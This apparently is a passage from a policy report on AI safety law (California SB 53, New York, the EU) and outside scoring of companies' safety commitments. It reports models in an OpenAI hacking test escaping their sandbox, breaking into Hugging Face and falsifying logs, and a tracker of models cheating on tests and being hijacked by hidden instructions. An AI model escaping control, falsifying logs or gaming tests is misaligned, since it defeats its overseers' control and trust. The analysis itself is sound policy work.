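This definition proved narrow in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models in a hacking test had escaped onto the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A state official told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the news site Mission Local. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two reasons: the attack caused no injury or catastrophe, and the law excludes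 this kind of test. The second reason is debatable because the exclusion covers only tests designed to provoke deception. OpenAI was measuring hacking ability, and its agents falsified some of their activity logs. The state could still have concluded that this deception did not increase catastrophic risk enough to require a report.

Mission Local reports that break-ins by models from Anthropic and Meta also fell outside the law. OpenAI has since asked California to make developers monitor models for such behaviour during training and testing (Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

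SB 53 also bars developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. It protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents, and only if they report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a superior or colleague with the power to act, not to a journalist. Late amendments narrowed the group of eligible employees, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). Other employees can still rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove for the employees it covers. Once an employee shows that the report probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

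Large developers must also let these employees report dangers anonymously inside the company, and must share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. This reporting duty could matter more to a listed company than the fine, because directors who received such a report and did nothing could hardly argue in an oversight suit that nobody had warned them.

### The first year of enforcement

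In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation of a breach, alleging that OpenAI had broken its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the coding model as a high cybersecurity risk, and the group read the framework as requiring extra safeguards against misaligned behaviour in such a model. OpenAI replied that the framework required these safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" (Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

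The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. The dispute shows how a company can benefit from its own unclear drafting, since it may be the only party that knows what it meant. A court could limit this advantage by reading ambiguous promises against the company that wrote them, but no court has yet had to decide whether to do so.

No fine under SB 53 was publicly known by early December 2026. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, partly over safety promises he called deceptive (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). The reported grounds were public nuisance and unfair competition. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

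*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and others, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving public bodies the power to check them. The checking is still the weaker part, since SB 53 requires a company to describe how it uses outside assessors but does not require an audit. In September 2026, California passed two laws that create standards and a registry for independent AI auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. In November, the state published recommendations for further legislation, including continuing oversight of developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

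### New York, Illinois and the threat from Washington

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The main differences are that it gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident, allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to supervise developers. In 2026 Illinois became the first state to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

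Congress could override all three laws, which is known as pre-emption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that created a task force to challenge such laws in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement arguing that federal rules already displace some state AI laws. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel a state law (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). Butler seems to be right on the main point, because an executive order cannot repeal a statute, but a court might find that a state law conflicts with federal law.

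The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July 2026, was the more serious threat to SB 53. It would have barred states from imposing new substantive requirements on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected to the proposal's three-year ban because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Technology companies want a single national standard, and their trade group argues that conflicting rules are especially costly for small firms.

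The bill's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, published an outline of a new version on November 19. The new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes, but Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. SB 53 therefore looks less likely to be overridden than it did in the summer.

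### The European Union's rules and who signed the code

The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. Every developer must document its models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test those models, assess and reduce serious risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. The law presumes systemic risk when training uses more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold, so the European rules reach more models.

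A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how to meet these duties. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to write a framework and to give the EU's AI Office a report on each model. The chapter is more specific than SB 53 about what the framework must contain. As METR notes, a signatory must define measurable levels of risk for each systemic danger, including at least one that the model has not reached. A company that lowered all its standards to match its latest model would break this rule, but SB 53 would allow the change if the company published its reasons.

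| Developer | Position in August 2025 |
|---|---|
| Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI | Signed all three chapters |
| xAI | Signed only the safety and security chapter |
| Meta | Signed none |

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced in July 2025 that the company would not sign the code. He argued that it created legal uncertainty, went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" and would hold back frontier models in Europe and the companies that build on them. He also cited a request by more than 40 European businesses to delay the Act. xAI accepted the safety chapter but called the copyright provisions an overreach.

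Meta's complaint about scope has some basis, since the code turns a few general sentences of law into dozens of specific measures. Although Meta refused to sign, it still has to show by other means that it meets the same legal duties, and it can expect more questions from regulators. Its April 2026 framework contains much of what the safety chapter requires, including a report with each frontier release.

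The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2026, though models on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Meta, which had revenue of about $200 billion in 2025, the maximum would be about $6 billion, or 6,000 times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission penalises breaches of the Act, not of the code, but it considers a company's commitments under the code when setting a fine.

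### When a safety claim misleads investors

Shareholders can also sue a listed company over a published safety claim. Under the main federal anti-fraud rule, they must show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a materially false or misleading statement, and that they lost money when the truth came out. Suppose a company tells investors that its robot folds laundry by itself, when in fact a person is steering it from another room. The shares rise from $100 to $130, then fall back to $100 when a newspaper reveals this. An investor who bought at $130 and still held the shares when the story broke has a plausible claim for $30 a share.

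Safety claims are harder to challenge in court. In 2023 Tesla shareholders brought a class action alleging that the company and Elon Musk had exaggerated the safety and abilities of its driver-assistance software, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, and how soon its cars would drive themselves. In September 2024 Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, of the federal court in San Francisco, dismissed the complaint as it then stood. She found that many of the statements were predictions or too vague to mislead an investor, and that the shareholders had not shown enough to suggest that Musk and the other executives knew the statements were false.

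The same reasoning would protect much of what companies write about frontier models. "We take safety seriously" is too vague to be false, and "we aim to test every model" is a statement of intention, but "we tested this model before release" is a factual claim that investors can check against the record. SB 53 probably helps investors, because a framework that a company must follow by law is harder to dismiss in court as an aspiration.

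Investors who buy in a public offering have an easier case, because the company is generally liable for a materially false statement in its registration statement even if the mistake was honest. SpaceX and Anthropic both went public in 2026, so descriptions of safety practices in their registration statements carry more legal risk than the same words in a blog post.

### Whether companies now promise less

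All these laws make it easier to punish a company for breaking a safety commitment than for making a weak one. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise a developer to replace "will" with "may", drop numerical limits and avoid naming the person who decides. If companies follow that advice, the laws could make safety frameworks more reliable but less useful, because the frameworks would commit companies to less.

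Some revisions fit this pattern. Anthropic and Meta both weakened their wording on pauses within four months of SB 53 taking effect, and Google's current framework no longer names the bodies that approve its decisions. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause, KQED reported in July 2026.

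But the timing is weak evidence that liability was the cause. Anthropic cited competition. It had also supported SB 53, according to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill, and would have had little reason to do so if it feared being held to its framework. A month before the governor signed the law, xAI wrote that it "may utilize" its thresholds. Microsoft's promise to pause development still stands.

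Google and Meta also added duties in the same revisions, which a company worried only about liability would have had no reason to do. Competition seems to better explain why companies dropped their pause commitments, while fear of liability may explain some of the vaguer wording. California's requirement that companies justify changes should eventually provide better evidence, although no company is likely to cite fear of a fine.

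The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory disclosure as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. But disclosure only reveals when a company weakens a safety commitment. Preventing this requires a minimum standard, such as the EU's measurable risk levels.

### Separate rules for robots

Safety rules for machines are much older than those for AI models, and they start with preventing ordinary injuries. The main international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, was last revised in 2025. One part covers the robot and the other its installation in a workplace, including guards, emergency stops and limits on speed and force near people. The standard is voluntary, but customers often require it and courts can treat it as evidence of good practice.

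ISO 10218 suits a robot arm bolted to the floor, which is usually safe once someone cuts the power, but a two-legged robot falls over when it loses power. A 90-kilogram humanoid whose centre of mass drops 0.8 metres releases about 700 joules, roughly 16 times its kinetic energy at a walking pace. Engineers therefore have to design a way for it to sit or kneel before it shuts down, and keep people away in case it cannot. In 2026, ISO was still developing ISO 25785-1, a standard for such self-balancing industrial robots. Hyundai and Tesla are preparing for mass production before the standard most relevant to Atlas and Optimus is finished.

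The European Union's new Machinery Regulation is due to replace the 2006 Machinery Directive on January 20, 2027. Unlike SB 53, it sets safety requirements that a product must meet before anyone can sell it. Makers must consider cybersecurity and how a machine's behaviour might change as it learns. An outside body must assess machines that use self-evolving, machine-learning systems for a safety function. Makers can avoid this assessment by giving the safety function to conventional controllers, as Fauna largely did with Sprout. It is also arguable whether a model that stops learning before it leaves the factory counts as self-evolving.

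The United States requires no comparable approval before sale. Employers have a general duty to keep workplaces free of serious recognised hazards, which would cover Atlas at Hyundai's plant in Georgia. A federal consumer-safety agency can seek a recall of a dangerous home robot, but usually only after it has gone on sale.

| Event | SB 53 framework | SB 53 incident report | Machine-safety rules |
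|---|---|---|---|
| A robot arm crushes a worker's hand because a guard is missing | No | No | Yes |
| A frontier model escapes its operators' control and its robot injures one person | Only if the danger could have been catastrophic | Yes | Yes |
| A home robot leaves a boiling pan within a child's reach | No | Probably not | Partly, through the maker's own risk assessment |
| A faulty update makes thousands of robots misjudge people's movements | Only if one incident could hurt more than 50 people and fits the definition | Only if a frontier model gets out of control and hurts someone | Partly |

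The boiling pan is the clearest case that neither set of rules covers. The fault is in the model's judgement. The robot's force, speed and brakes may all be within their limits, and the model has no dangerous knowledge of weapons or hacking. Google's ASIMOV tests measure this judgement, but neither SB 53 nor the current robot standards set a minimum score for a model before it goes into a home.

Under the Machinery Regulation, a digital change that creates a new hazard can require a new assessment, but only if the manufacturer had not foreseen or planned the change. A manufacturer that plans from the start to replace its robot's AI model every few months may be able to argue that no update, even a faulty one, requires a new assessment.

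## How far companies keep their commitments, by outside measurement

Outside researchers were checking companies' safety promises before any law made them binding. By the simplest counts, companies have kept a little over half of them. Twenty companies agreed at or after the Seoul summit to publish a safety framework, and by METR's count twelve had done so by December 2025. For companies that made an earlier set of promises to the White House, public evidence supported an average of 53% of what the promises covered. Other researchers grade how much the promises require of a company, or how its models behave, and a company can do well on one measure and badly on another.

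### Promises to the White House and in Seoul

In 2023 fifteen companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect the weights from theft and report on safety. Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and checked them against what each company had published up to the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately. They agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the rest.

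OpenAI met 25 of the 30 items and Apple met four. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. These scores do not prove that their security is poor, because only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, and companies have good reason to keep their defences secret. The highest average, 92% for marking AI-generated content, is inflated because companies that make no images or audio automatically got full marks. The average among the eight that do make them was 84%.

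A "yes" can also be weak evidence that a company kept its commitment. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations. Eight months after the study period, Reuters published internal rules that let Meta's chatbots have romantic conversations with children. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if a company acted differently elsewhere, because the commitments were too vague to support a stricter test. All sixteen companies met the item on reporting what their models can do, but they would presumably have reported this anyway to sell the models. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether the commitments changed companies' behaviour.

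The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is easier to check, since a framework either exists or does not. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six of the eight companies that had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Mistral, a French developer, and Zhipu, a Chinese developer now called Z.ai, still had none in mid-2026. The Seoul promise to disclose models' risks is harder to check, as the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro showed.

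### How much the frameworks promise

A company can publish a framework that commits it to little. Stelling and her co-authors at SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, graded the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% to 100%, giving more credit for "we will" than for "we may consider". Anthropic scored highest with 34%, and OpenAI scored 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest with 8%.

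Meta's score of 21% shows what such a number measures. The weights come from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), a scoring sheet that uses the same criteria. Four of them concern decision-making, and they count equally:

| Criterion | Meta's score |
|---|---|
| Someone is responsible for each major risk | 10% |
| Managers have a dedicated risk committee | 25% |
| The company has rules for deciding whether to go ahead | 75% |
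| Staff know whom to alert after an incident | 10% |

Meta's score for decision-making is therefore:

(10 + 25 + 75 + 10) / 4 = 30%

Decision-making makes up a quarter of the score for risk governance. Meta did worse on most of the rest, such as auditing and independent advice, and ended up with 15%. Risk governance is in turn one of four equally weighted parts. The others are identifying risks (23%), analysing them (27%) and treating them (20%), so the total is:

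(23 + 27 + 20 + 15) / 4 ≈ 21%

Each decision-making criterion counts for one sixty-fourth of the total. If Meta had put a named person in charge of every risk and earned 100% on that criterion instead of 10%, its total would have risen by 1.4 percentage points. The 21% means Meta's 2025 document contained about a fifth of what the researchers wanted in writing. It does not measure how likely Meta's models are to cause harm.

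The scores on individual criteria are more informative than the totals. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for their rules on whether to go ahead with a model, but few said who could stop it. Eight scored zero for having a senior risk officer, and seven scored zero for internal audits. Only G42, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, clearly described a risk committee of managers. None of the twelve promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference, although METR has since published a critical review of Anthropic. Amazon, which specified its encryption standards, scored 74% for describing how it protects model weights, while Meta scored 10% and xAI scored zero.

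A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Each of those practices has already been put in writing by at least one AI company, which helps answer the complaint that the standard is unrealistic. The researchers accept that their full standard is an aspiration, since aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop theirs.

The study has a disclosed conflict of interest because SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24%. Some grades are also out of date. Anthropic's 34% is for a version of its framework that still contained the company's promise to pause training, and Meta replaced its framework in April 2026.

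Some companies had already removed commitments that the researchers would have credited. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4 exceeded the cyberattack thresholds when xAI released it in July 2025, and the final framework, published the next month, left those thresholds out. A study that compared Grok 4 only with the final framework would therefore have found no broken promise.

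### The AI Safety Index

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which appears about twice a year. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies but not Microsoft or Amazon. The institute's staff collected evidence up to June 3 on 37 indicators in six areas, and sent each company a questionnaire, which five answered. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

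The table also includes scores from two Future of Life Institute reports, *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) and the winter edition, *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 | Latest grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ |
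| Z.ai | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | 0.33 | F |

Small changes in these scores mean little. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C because its score fell 0.03 points, to just below the 2.3 required for a C+. The panel had also gained a member since December, and the institute had added two indicators, on military use and on how companies respond to serious incidents.

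xAI's fall is too large to dismiss in this way. The obvious explanation is the scandal over Grok's sexualised images, which the graders criticised, but xAI already had an F for current harms in December. It lost more ground on governance, where it went from D to F, and on sharing information, where it went from C to D. It also failed to return the questionnaire for the first time. Meta rose after it published a fuller framework, and the graders noticed that its attitude to the risks of advanced AI had changed along with its leadership.

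Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B- between the two latest editions, although the company had dropped its promise to pause in the meantime. The graders objected, and one wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". But they also considered its framework the most detailed of the five published. Because a single grade covers both the detail of a framework and the strength of its commitments, it can rise even when a company withdraws its most demanding promise. Judging whether companies keep their word therefore requires the graders' comments as well as the grades.

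Those comments are mostly critical and cover the weakened pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the weakening as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. Nobody had run controlled trials of whether the flagship models help people cause harm. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. Meta had described a reasonable one to the institute, but the graders marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

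The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, so it is not a neutral observer. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, and another is whether the company answered the institute's questionnaire. A company trying to build superintelligence is unlikely to earn the first, but the effect on its total is probably small because there are 37 indicators. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, signed the November 2026 statement that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" four months after the institute's index had ranked it first. The two positions are compatible because Anthropic ranked first with a poor grade, a C+.

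### Transparency fell in 2025

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on how much they tell the public about their main models. It has 100 items, with one point for each adequate disclosure. Thirty-four concern what goes into a model, such as training data, computing power and energy. The rest concern the model itself and what happens once people use it. Much of the index has little to do with catastrophic risk, so a high score does not mean that a model is safe.

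The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and then fell to 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. No company adequately explained how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. That matters for safety claims too, because a model trained on a test's questions may score well without having the ability the test is supposed to measure.

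Part of the fall in scores comes from changes in method. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers replaced some items, raised the standard for others, and added companies that had never taken part. In 2024 every company submitted its own report. In 2025 seven did, and the researchers wrote the reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). Companies that put in more effort tend to score higher.

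But the changes in method cannot explain all of the decline, because companies that faced the same new items lost very different numbers of points. Among four companies that had all written their own reports, Amazon lost 2 points, Google 6, OpenAI 14 and Meta 29, half its score. Some companies also stopped disclosing information they had previously published. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that a company's score depends mostly on how much it chooses to prioritise transparency, and little on industry-wide incentives. California and the European Union have since begun to require some of these disclosures, so a later edition could test whether the law is a stronger incentive.

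### Credit for publishing

Mistral came last in the AI Safety Index and objected that the index does not suit the way it develops AI, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral makes open models and cannot monitor the copies that people download. Tegmark replied that the institute had contacted the company "many, many times" without getting an answer to its questionnaire. His reply does not fully answer the objection, because a developer of open models will lose points for some missing safeguards however careful it is. But such a developer can still test a model before releasing it and say what result would make it hold the model back. Mistral promised in Seoul to publish a framework for doing this but has not.

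A more general objection is that these studies reward companies for publishing documents. A company with careful engineers will score badly if it publishes little, and a good policy team may earn a company a high score whatever its engineers do. The researchers largely concede this. The Future of Life Institute admits that it cannot verify companies' claims or always tell poor transparency from poor practice, and it uses the questionnaire to let companies describe internal work. Stelling and colleagues answer that they chose practices a company ought to document publicly, and that outsiders cannot tell whether a company has good undisclosed practices or none without an independent audit.

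The reply is convincing on whether the public can rely on a company, but less so on which company is safest, as the rankings show. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta's framework described concrete ways its models could cause a disaster, while Google's relied more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". The AI Safety Index, which also considers research, testing and incidents, places Google well ahead of Meta.

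Testing the models directly avoids relying on company documents. In December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, launched a tracker with 17 sets of tests. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, one set measures how often a model cheats to get a good score instead of doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 4.1%, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Another set measures whether an attacker can take over a model by hiding instructions in what it reads. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with attackers succeeding within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time.

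A single grade for Google would hide this difference between its models. The tracker also has limits, because the cheating test has only 25 scenarios and good behaviour in a test does not show that a company followed its framework when it released the model. Gray Swan says it funds its public tests itself, but it developed 12 new ones with Nvidia, whose models it also grades. Attackers took over one of Nvidia's models 94.3% of the time, the worst result on that test, so Nvidia did not obviously benefit.

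None of these indexes or framework comparisons covers robots.

### Listed companies and founders

The studies show no clear link between a stock-market listing and how well companies keep their commitments. In the White House study, the ten listed companies and the six private ones both averaged about 53%. Among the twelve companies with safety frameworks, the six that were listed in 2025 averaged 17% and the six private ones 21%, but Anthropic and OpenAI account for the whole difference, as the other four private companies averaged 15%. In the latest AI Safety Index, the two highest-scoring companies and the three lowest were all private when the institute stopped collecting evidence. Anthropic and xAI's owner, SpaceX, had not yet listed at that point.

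| Company | Who controlled it | White House promises, end of 2024 | Framework, 2025 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | Founders | 77% | 20% | 2.01 |
| Meta | Founder | 67% | 21% | 1.32 |
| Microsoft | Widely held | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | Widely held | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| xAI | Founder | Did not sign | 16% | 0.65 |

Founder control makes no visible difference either. Alphabet and Meta, which are founder-controlled, averaged 72% on the White House commitments, while Microsoft and Amazon, which are not, averaged 70%. Their framework scores are also within three points of one another. xAI, another founder-controlled company, did worse than these four, but it is also the youngest of the five.

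There are too few companies to draw conclusions about causes. Moving one company to the other group would change most of these averages, and the groups also differ in age, products and home country. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI were founded with safety as a stated aim and sell little except AI, and either fact could explain their lead.

Of the six companies that the transparency index has scored in all three editions, Meta ranked first in 2023 and last in 2025. Mark Zuckerberg controlled the company throughout, so founder control alone cannot explain either result. Meta's AI strategy changed in those two years, and Zuckerberg was free to choose either openness or secrecy.
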